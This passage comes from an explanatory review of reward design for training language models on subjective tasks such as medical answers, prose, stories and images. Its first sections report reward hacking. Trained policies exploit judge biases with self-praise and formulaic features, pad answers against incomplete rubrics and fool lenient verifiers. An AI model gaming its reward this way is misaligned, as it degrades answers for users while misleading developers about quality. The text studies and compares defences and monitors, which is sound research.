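The odds ratio measures whether the planted feature was more common in successful answers (above 1) or unsuccessful ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the sooner hacking began, probably because training on good answers also reinforces whatever features they happen to contain. There were only six runs, and the highest ratios were close to 1, so the results mainly show that hacking starts later when the feature appears mostly in bad answers.

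Wang and colleagues suggest that no hacking appeared in the other two runs because the features were rare in those tasks. The policy can't learn that a blessing earns a bonus until it happens to write one. Longer training might have led to hacking, so a few hundred steps without it don't prove that a judge is safe.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, except in the format run. A policy can exploit a bias only as fast as it can learn to produce what the judge scores highly, and the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time when asked for it, compared with at least 95% for each of the other planted features.

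The hacking lowered scores on HealthBench and WritingBench. Training on the medical rubric without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. WritingBench scores fell in every run, and fell more when the reward had a planted bias. However, the instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored slightly higher than the original model on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers. The team suspects that the benchmark's judge rewarded the same tricks. If so, a second judge with similar biases would also miss the hacking.

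The planted biases are cruder than natural ones because each run had only one, and its bonus was all or nothing. The rubric score is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the judge that produces it has its own biases.

### A careless judge and an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied natural flaws instead in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They asked whether hacking comes from the verifier (the judge that marks criteria during training) misapplying the rubric or from the rubric leaving something out.

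They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with two verifiers, and compared both verifiers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that played no part in the reward. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

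Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier in the same way. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

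For 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion, like the lenient judge who passed Anna's speech as "vivid and concise" because it was vivid. For 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. For the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria and asking for explicit statements should help with either verifier.

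The team then tested the rubric itself by asking the panel of three models to compare the original model with the policy trained on medical questions with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. The strong verifier roughly halved the overall decline in medicine and reduced it by more in science, but didn't eliminate it.

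The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible reason. Criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. The trained policy's medical answers were 2.8 times as long as the original model's.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The judges without a rubric still had to rate conciseness and were told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Someone who wanted thorough answers might have agreed with the rubric more often. But the loss of accuracy is hard to defend by any standard, and Mahmoud and colleagues also found more incorrect claims as training went on. They trained each combination only once and present the link between the rubric's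 weights and the decline as a correlation.

### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to discourage shortcuts by making the reward less predictable. At each training step, the method drops a random share of the rubric's criteria from the score. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies "well-organised" gets no credit for it when that criterion is dropped. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no more compute than ordinary training.

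The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. In ordinary medical training of the largest model, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in science training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

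Hiding about half of the criteria slowed the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the largest model averaged 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% under ordinary training. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

However, dropout hardly changed the best scores reached during training. Ordinary training peaked at 67.5% in science, well above the average late in training with dropout. A developer who stopped at the peak would therefore have a better model than one who used dropout and kept training. Finding the peak is difficult in practice because Claude costs about twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

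Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in several criteria. If three criteria express one requirement, hiding each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. In the team's main comparison, this raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single training runs, and the one setting that was repeated gave inconsistent results. In medicine, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2% with half of the criteria hidden, 3 points better than with ordinary training. A second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%, no better than ordinary training. The large improvement in science is less likely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones in medicine could be.

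Dropout doesn't make up for a criterion that is missing from the rubric. If the rubric for Anna's speech doesn't cover whether the story is true, hiding half of the criteria won't make the policy more honest.

### What each defence can catch

These experiments all concern medicine, science or following instructions, where quality is easier to audit than in art or conversation. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel members agreed with one another on 95–97% of criteria, far more often than the designers in *DesignPref* agreed about screens. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a gradual decline in taste would be much harder to notice, and a small panel of readers could easily miss a slight one.

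The defences also differ in which flaws they address:

| Defence | Noise | Learnable bias | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge | Shows how much of the gain is real | Reveals biases it doesn't share | Reveals it only if the judge looks beyond the rubric |
| Ensemble of judges in the reward | Averages it out | Weakens biases that only some members have | No help if all use the same rubric |
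| Revising the rubric | Little effect | Penalises tricks that someone has noticed | Adds criteria that someone has missed |
| Hiding criteria at random | Adds some | Weakens shortcuts tied to a few criteria | No help |
| Limit on drift | Little effect | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Early stopping | Little effect | Avoids the late decline | Works if the stopping signal covers the missing quality |
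| Human spot checks | Too few to average it out | Catch visible tricks | Can catch faults that nobody foresaw |

Developers usually limit drift by penalizing the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty applies to every change, good or bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping and did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty in all their runs, and the policies still exploited the verifiers.

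Early stopping needs a signal other than the training reward, which kept rising almost to the end of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier. They propose a signal that requires no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the team compares how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training works, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the method measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect problems with qualities that the rubric leaves out.

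An ensemble's scores are used in training, so the policy can learn to exploit errors that all the ensemble's members share. A held-out judge can use the same models, but it doesn't affect training and can only detect problems. For tact or prose, the held-out judge should sometimes compare whole outputs without the training rubric, because a judge using the same rubric would miss whatever the rubric omits.

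People are slower than any of these, but they may be more reliable at spotting tricks than at judging taste. Five of the CHERRL researchers independently marked 120 answers for whether a planted trick was absent, emerging or dominant, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. Pairs of researchers gave the same label 85% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90, far higher than for the preferences in *DesignPref*. They had practised on examples and knew which trick to look for, so an outsider would do worse. Still, it is much easier to tell whether every speech now ends with the same phrase than whether the speeches are getting better.

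Wang and colleagues recommend that auditors look for a suspicious habit in the outputs, count how often it appears at checkpoints spaced across the whole of training, and then read more closely around the point where it starts to spread. They built an AI agent that does this from the training logs, without seeing the planted bonus. The agent found the hacking in all six runs, its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors that judged each checkpoint separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An early version of the agent mostly compared the first and last checkpoints, and it dated the start of hacking in one run to step 631 instead of step 116.

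## Writing quality

Writing quality is how well what a text includes and leaves out, its order, and its wording work for the intended reader. A reward for prose must resist obvious tricks and also give the better of two clean, competent texts a higher score.

### Five stand-ins for good writing

Five other properties tend to accompany good writing and are easier to measure, so developers often use them as proxies. Each can come apart from quality, as in these versions of the speech for Tomas's funeral:

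| Property | Hard case |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The story of Tomas mending a neighbour's bicycle is the best passage in the speech, and it never happened. |
| Instruction following | The speech has 262 words instead of 250, and cutting twelve would spoil its last line. |
| Fluency | "Tomas touched the lives of everyone he met" is smooth and could describe anybody. "He fixed bikes. Radios. Me, once." is choppy and sounds like someone who knew him. |
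| Popularity | A surprise joke at the end would win votes from strangers online and upset the mourners. |
| Resemblance to human text | An uncle's speech is unmistakably human: it rambles, repeats itself and gets the dates wrong. |

The false story should disqualify a funeral speech, but the same passage would be harmless in a short story. The extra twelve words may not matter to Anna. As for human origin, the trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study preferred machine-written excerpts to human-written ones after the model had learned from an author's complete works.

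Proxies for writing quality mostly rise with quality among poor texts, because weak writing also tends to contain errors and ignore the request. The correlation is weaker among good texts, which are what a model produces by the end of a successful training run.

### What Reddit votes teach a reward model

One cheap source of judgements is r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to prompts and other users vote on them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them.

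Raw votes partly measure exposure, so the team kept only stories with at least 10 votes and pairs with a clear difference in votes. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won by being online for longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Without that step, a small reward model learned to usually choose the longer story.

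The best scalar model and the best generative model both matched the votes on 78% of test pairs. The strongest prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a 2025 model), reached 73%. A generative model that was also trained on GPT-4.1's explanations to explain its choices reached 72%.

To find out what voters reward, the team trained a simple model on 32 automatically discovered features of the stories, and it predicted 61.2% of the votes correctly. Voters favoured detailed inner thoughts, stories that comment on themselves, and witty or dark dialogue, and they marked down long passages of world-building. The researchers also read 50 pairs of stories themselves and noticed that the winners often had a twist or an unexpected joke. These qualities can be literary virtues, but they also appeal to people scrolling through a forum.

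The reward model did much worse on new stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and 46 online workers compared the two. The workers chose the higher-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, possibly because the 64 stories were too alike for the best and worst to differ much. Whatever the reason, training a policy on this reward would optimise for preferences that these readers barely shared.

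### Pairs without obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could recognise the better of two texts when neither had obvious flaws. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, covering 51 kinds of writing from poems to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed those with serious errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. The benchmark includes a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

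Scalar reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, and prompted judges 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The three generative reward models averaged 64.6% across English and Chinese. The 81.8% that the paper's abstract compares with the other groups' averages is the best generative model's score in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the weakest scored 50.3% in Chinese.

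Ying and colleagues' results cast doubt on their suggestion that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. The weakest generative model also reasons first, and the prompted judges with extra reasoning did no better than the others. In *LitBench*, explanations lowered accuracy. Something about the best model's training probably matters more than its written reasoning.

The English results also appear to contain a copying error. Two scalar models have the same average, the same spread and the same accuracy in seven of eight genres, differing only in functional documents (48.0% and 49.0%), although one is a 7-billion-parameter model built to judge mathematics and the other is a 27-billion-parameter general model. Leaving out both rows would raise the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the main finding holds. Including the mathematics model is a separate problem, since there is little reason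 to expect it to judge poems well.

Length is a more troubling problem, because the paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the better English texts average 1,450 words and the worse ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, because a minority of the better texts are very long. The standard deviation is 1,802 words for the better texts, three times that for the worse ones. A judge that favors longer texts would therefore have an advantage, and the paper doesn't report how the best model performs on pairs of equal length.

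The paper also emphasizes models whose scores vary widely between genres, such as one that scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. If so, the model got two of the 11 pairs right, and a sample that small is weak evidence of its grasp of poetry.

### Choosing one story in four

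*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on the harder task of finding the best of four stories, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose correctly in 66.3% of 1,133 sets. Several scalar models did worse than guessing, including one at 14.9%, so they must have given higher scores for some feature that made a story less likely to be labelled best.

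The benchmark's labels depend partly on language models' preferences. For the machine-written stories, four language models ranked the candidates and people checked the majority's ranking. People ranked stories from scratch only where the models strongly disagreed. Checkers may accept a ranking they wouldn't have produced, so the benchmark probably favours judges whose preferences resemble those of the four models.

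Existing reward models did worse when a human wrote the better story. In those sets, the human story was always labelled as better, so the test can't show whether a judge would recognise a machine-written story that was better than the human one.

The team then trained its own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs from four sources:

- About 6,000 pairs set a widely read human story against a less popular one of a similar kind.
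- About 30,000 set a human story against a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending.
- About 10,000 set two machine-written continuations against each other, where only one of the models had seen the human author's continuation. The team treated that model's version as better.
- The rest were pairs of machine-written stories that another language model had judged.

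The third source replaced a simpler method, in which Xia and colleagues trained the reward model directly on comparisons of human and machine-written stories. That model quickly learned to distinguish the two but judged stories less well. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of text. They tested their assumptions about the second and third sources on only 20 samples each.

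StoryReward, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% before training. When it and other reward models each chose from 16 stories written for the same premise, people ranked StoryReward's choice lower in fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons.

### Learning from editors' corrections

Votes and rankings compare whole stories, which differ in plot, characters and wording all at once. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu learn a reward from professional edits instead:

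1. A language model writes a paragraph.
2. A professional writer marks the weak passages, such as clichés or needless explanation, and rewrites them. The writer also scores the paragraph before and after.
3. The original and the edited version become a training pair, in which the edited version is the better one.
4. A reward model learns to predict the writer's preferences and scores.
5. When someone needs a better paragraph, a language model drafts several revisions and the reward model picks one.

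Both versions of a paragraph have nearly the same content, so comparing them mostly tests the wording. In 66% of comparisons, nine experienced writers preferred the revision that the reward model selected, and this rose to 72% where its scores differed by more than a point. But the reward model was choosing among finished texts, which exploits its flaws much less than training does.

An editor's correction also can't rescue a dull idea, which may be why this reward model doesn't work for whole stories. Xia and colleagues found that it picked the best of four no more often than chance. Fein and colleagues ran the opposite test and found that their vote-trained model couldn't recognise expert edits:

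| Reward model learned from | Task | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | Predict Reddit votes | 78% | 50% |
| Reddit votes | Match readers of new machine-written stories | 56.4% | 50% |
| Reddit votes | Pick the expert-edited paragraph | 47.8% | 50% |
| Expert edits | Pick the best of four stories | 24.0% | 25% |
| Mixed story pairs | Pick the best of four stories | 75.0% | 25% |

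A reward model can predict one group's judgements of one kind of text without learning what makes writing good in general. For example, a model that predicts votes on fantasy stories probably won't help a developer much with improving paragraphs in business letters.

### Expert-aligned rubrics

AI labs have said little publicly about how they trade writing against other skills. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, states that the current focus on verifiable rewards doesn't obviously improve communication with users and "may in fact worsen it", but doesn't test this. Sam Altman's admission about GPT-5.2 concerned where OpenAI had put its effort, so it doesn't show that training a model to code makes its prose worse either.

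The Meta team studied the judge as another cause of bad prose. They took published computer science papers, removed one section from each, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals. Without a rubric, they preferred the replacement 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard machine-written rubric, they scored the replacement higher every time.

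The rubrics were partly to blame. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so a section that crammed in the whole paper scored well. A human author writing a conclusion leaves out most of the details because the reader has just read them, but those omissions lowered the score.

The team's remedy is RL-XAR, short for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It learns rubrics that score the expert's text above the model's:

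1. A general instruction tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given paper and section. The model produces four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge scores the human section and a machine-written one from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program averages the scores and reduces the result if the text is too long or too short.
3. Another language model, the optimiser, receives the average scores and short reports on each example, with the worst failures first. It doesn't see the texts. It then rewrites the general instruction to widen the gap in the human's favour.
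4. The cycle repeats, and the team keeps the instruction that works best.

If $R_i$ is the rubric for example $i$, with human text $h_i$ and machine text $m_i$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R_i(h_i) - R_i(m_i)\big].$$

In the first test, the optimiser learned from eight papers and the team checked the result on five others. On those five, the average score for human-written sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the average for machine-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Three quarters of the change in the gap between them therefore came from lower scores for the machine-written sections.

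The policy then trains on the learned rubrics. The team can repeat the process, each time learning new rubrics against the improved policy, until the optimiser no longer finds a gap. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to detect them.

### Papers, stories and Wikipedia articles

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on three tasks. A much larger Qwen model judged the outputs during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final test. The scores below are scaled so that the human text gets 10:

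| Task | Before training | After RL-XAR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing section of a paper | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) |
| Next 300 words of a novel | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) |
| Section of a Wikipedia article | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For papers, the team learned three successive sets of rubrics, trained on the first two, and reported each model's lowest score across all three. On the held-out third set, the trained model and Claude 5.5 Opus tied at 9.6. For stories, a different judge scored the policy using the same rubrics it was trained on, so the score is better evidence of how well training worked than of whether the stories are better than Claude's.

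The team attributes the small gain on Wikipedia mainly to a training judge that was too weak. Another likely cause is missing knowledge, because the model had to write a section from little more than a title and a heading, and a rubric can't supply the facts about an obscure subject. The larger models, which have more knowledge, scored far higher.

The choice of judge still matters. With the same learned rubrics, the 27-billion-parameter model rated machine-written text above human text for both stories and Wikipedia articles, while three stronger judges rated the human text higher.

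Two small blind comparisons support the rubric scores. The researchers read sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model's to the original Qwen's by 16 to 2. They objected that the original tried to cover the whole paper and included needless numbers. They also preferred the trained model's stories by 19 to 1, partly because the original relied on similes such as air that hung "like a warm cloth".

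Margins like these are very unlikely to be luck. But the judges had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also compared the trained model only with its starting point, and nobody compared it blind with Claude or the human authors.

### Quality or a telltale sign?

RL-XAR works only if the expert text is better, the rubric detects that it is better rather than some sign that a human wrote it, and training with the rubric produces better prose.

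The first assumption is weakest for the papers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a language model, rated 400 papers for writing quality, and the team used the 13 highest-rated as its expert examples for learning the rubrics. A model's judgement therefore chose the standard that was supposed to correct machine judgement. No independent readers confirmed that the original sections were better than the machine-written ones. If some of the replacements were better, the pairwise judges were sometimes right to prefer them, and the optimiser learned to mark down good work. The standard is much more convincing for stories, where the examples came from winners of the Nobel and early Pulitzer prizes, and for Wikipedia, where they came from articles that human editors had approved.

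The team's best evidence that the rubrics measure quality is that better human papers have a larger lead over GPT-5.6. Sections from high-quality papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's sections, compared with 0.95 for medium-quality papers and 0.37 for low-quality ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship should give all three groups about the same lead. However, the quality ratings seem to come from the same model as before, which was asked to reward conciseness, among other things. The ratings and the rubrics may agree simply because both reward it.

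The instruction learned in the first test shows how a rubric can mix standards of quality with conventions. It sensibly penalises sections that stray outside their purpose. But it also treats any mention of a paper's own method in a related-work section as a critical failure, and it forbids exact results in an introduction. Meta's paper breaks both rules, since its related-work sections name the team's methods and explain how they differ from earlier ones, and one of its introductions gives exact scores. Readers usually find such passages useful. A rule against them may distinguish these 13 papers from machine-written text without improving anyone's writing.

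The second set of paper rubrics supports the same conclusion. The team learned it after one round of training to catch the policy's remaining faults. The policy scored only 7.0 on it, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model, so training on the first rubrics had made the writing worse in some way they didn't cover. Yet most of the other models scored higher than the human authors on this second set. Because it reflects the faults of one policy at one point in training, it is useful for training that policy but is a poor general measure of prose.

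Training also changed the stories in ways that the rubric missed. The trained model averaged 27 words per sentence, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 for the untrained model. It also used more semicolons than the human authors and about half as many paragraphs. The novels were old enough to be out of copyright, so the model may have learned an exaggerated version of their period style.

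The team countered this with a code-based reward that compares 12 countable features with the human passage. A feature earns full marks within one standard deviation of the human value and less as it moves further away. The team then multiplied the rubric score by the average of the 12 marks. Average sentence length fell to about 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. A judge that gives the same score to sentences of 20 and 27 words needs some such supplement, but matching the author's sentence length again measures resemblance, which keeps the policy from drifting but doesn't make its sentences good.

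### Style and constraints in one reward

A model trained only for style may write a beautiful speech that runs to 400 words when the prompt asked for a shorter one. Subtracting a fixed penalty for breaking a constraint is simple, but no single penalty suits every group of answers.

Suppose a reward model gives four speeches 8, 7, 6 and 5 for style, and the best one breaks the word limit. A penalty of 1 lowers its score to 7, which is still above the group's average, so training continues to encourage it. The penalty has to exceed 2 to bring the score below 6, the average of the other three. If the others averaged 7.8, any penalty above 0.2 would be enough. A very large penalty would work in both cases, but group-relative training divides by the spread of the rewards, so the differences between the other speeches' style scores would shrink to almost nothing.

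*RLMR* (2025), a method for training on mixed rewards, adjusts the balance for each group:

1. A reward model scores every answer for writing quality.
2. A separate verifier checks whether each answer meets the constraints.
3. The method sets the relative weight of the two so that an answer that breaks a constraint ends up below the group's average.
4. Group-relative training then discourages that answer, however well written it is.

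The paper tested models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. It reports a rise from 83.36% to 86.65% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. Experts preferred the method's writing in 72.75% of comparisons. The improvement in both skills is encouraging because Huang and colleagues found that training on creative tasks alone harmed instruction-following.

The method assumes that every constraint matters more than any amount of style. Anna might disagree in the case of the 262-word speech with a fine last line. The method also can't help when all the answers break the rule, since they can't all score below their own average.

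### Rewarding a plan by the real next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, avoid judges of style altogether. Their reward, called VR-CLI (verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement), uses a chapter that a human author has already written:

1. The policy reads a condensed account of a novel so far and a brief synopsis of what comes next. It reasons about the story and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter.
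2. A language model whose weights stay fixed calculates how likely the author's real chapter is without the plan, then with it.
3. The more the plan raises that likelihood, the higher its reward.
4. After training, the fixed model writes new chapters from the policy's plans.

The calculation uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next words or word fragments. If $x$ is the story so far, $a$ the plan and $y$ the real chapter, the improvement is

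$$100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19 gives a 5% improvement. The policy can't raise this percentage with flattery or self-praise, because nobody judges the plan itself. Human readers preferred chapters written from the trained policy's plans to those from the alternatives on almost every measure, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy.

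The reward still favours the original author's choices. If the heroine forgives her brother in the real chapter, a plan in which she leaves without a word will probably make the real text less likely and so earn nothing, even if it would lead to a better chapter. The reward also applies only to the plan. It can teach a policy to anticipate where a story should go, but it doesn't improve the sentences, which a fixed model writes.

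### Why preference training makes writing alike

If a model gives 10,000 bereaved people the same moving letter, each of them may be satisfied. Ordinary comparisons don't penalise this sameness, because a rater who compares two letters for one recipient can't see what the other 9,999 received.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real open-ended requests and compared many models' answers. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. The similarity between companies' models could come from shared training data, from models learning from each other's outputs, or from similar preference training. The study doesn't separate these causes.

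*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) offers a mathematical account of how preference training could contribute. It proposes that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text even when it is no better. In one set of human preferences, raters tended to choose the answer that an untuned language model found more likely, even between answers that were equally correct. The paper models the learned reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

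$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the answer's probability before preference training and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If training maximises this reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

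Suppose the starting model compares time to a river in 60% of its responses and to a moth in the other 40%, and both metaphors are equally good. Without the bias, these shares would stay the same. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 4, the exponent is 5, and the river's share rises to $0.6^5/(0.6^5+0.4^5)$, or about 88%. A slight preference for the familiar can therefore remove most of the variety, especially when $\beta$ is small, which lets the policy move further from the starting model.

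The paper's remedy changes the prompt and keeps the reward the same. Asking the model for several answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This suggests that at least some of the variety survives preference training but doesn't show up when users ask for one answer, as they usually do.

A pooled score pushes the policy towards one style for everybody, even with better raters, so improving the raters wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. VR-CLI is less prone to this because the plans it rewards vary from novel to novel.

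### Paying for difference as well as quality

Developers can also reward diversity during training. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues measure how much each training story differs from others for the same prompt, and give more weight to preference pairs in which the better story is unusual. An unusual story must still win its comparison, so the model doesn't learn to be strange for its own sake. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories about as diverse as the human-written ones in the data and similar in quality to GPT-4o's.

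*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The method uses a trained classifier to identify which answers in a group are essentially the same, then multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the rest. The paper reports gains in quality and novelty on open-ended tasks.

A simple version could multiply each answer's score by the share of other answers that differ from it. Suppose three speeches tell the bicycle story and score 8 each, while a fourth describes how Tomas sang out of tune in church and scores 7. Each bicycle speech differs from only one of the other three, so its reward is 8 × 1/3, or about 2.7. The singing speech differs from all three, so its reward stays at 7. Training will then encourage the less common idea, which was almost as good.

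Multiplication gives no reward to unique nonsense that scores 0 for quality. But a unique speech that scores only 3 would still beat the three good bicycle speeches, so the method needs a minimum standard of quality or a weaker adjustment for uniqueness. Also, if the classifier treats a change of names as a new idea, the policy can earn the bonus by retelling the bicycle story with a radio instead.

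## Visual aesthetics in images, web pages and slides

Visual aesthetics is how good something looks to the people who will see it. Suppose Anna wants a picture of her father's blue bicycle for the cover of the funeral programme, and a web page with the details of the service. A beautiful picture of a red bicycle would fail on fidelity, which means showing what she asked for. A technically clean picture, sharp and with correctly drawn spokes, could still be dull, while a blurred family snapshot could be lovely. An elegant web page in pale grey text would be hard for Tomas's older friends to read. A pleasant page with a centred heading, a purple gradient and three rounded boxes would be unoriginal, because so many machine-made pages look like that.

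A combined score can hide which of these qualities improved. In *GDB-Reward* (2026), for instance, training improved adherence to the specification more than visual appeal. Such a model would more reliably give Anna a picture of a blue bicycle, but the picture might not look much better.

A program can read exact font sizes, colours and positions from a web page's code, but an image is only a grid of pixels, so rewards for images depend almost entirely on learned models.

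### How image scorers learn what people like

Most early image scorers start from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or text into a list of numbers, and a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, released an aesthetic predictor, a small network that takes CLIP's numbers for a picture and outputs a score. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so if the prompt asks for a blue bicycle, a picture of a red one can score just as well.

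Three scorers from 2023 learned from people's choices between images and do take the prompt into account. PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score) retrain CLIP itself on those choices. ImageReward uses a related model, BLIP, and compares features of the image with features of the text. HPSv3 (2025) replaced CLIP with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images.

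Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tested these scorers and their own, DiNa-LRM, on four collections of human choices. The figures are the percentage of pairs on which each scorer gave the preferred image a higher score, where guessing would give 50%:

| Scorer | ImageReward's test set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
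| PickScore | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| DiNa-LRM | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |

HPSv3 leads HPSv2 by 4.7 points on average, but more than half of that lead comes from HPDv3, a dataset from the same project as HPSv3. On the other three datasets, the lead averages 2.5 points. No scorer exceeds 67% on ImageReward's test set, possibly because its labellers disagreed more often.

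### Training an image generator on the scores

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. A developer can use a score to improve such a model in two main ways.

Reward feedback learning (ReFL) uses the scorer's gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score. Liu and colleagues' version has four steps:

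1. The generator runs most of its 40 denoising steps in the ordinary way.
2. At one of the last ten steps, it predicts the finished picture.
3. The scorer scores the prediction.
4. Training changes the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score.

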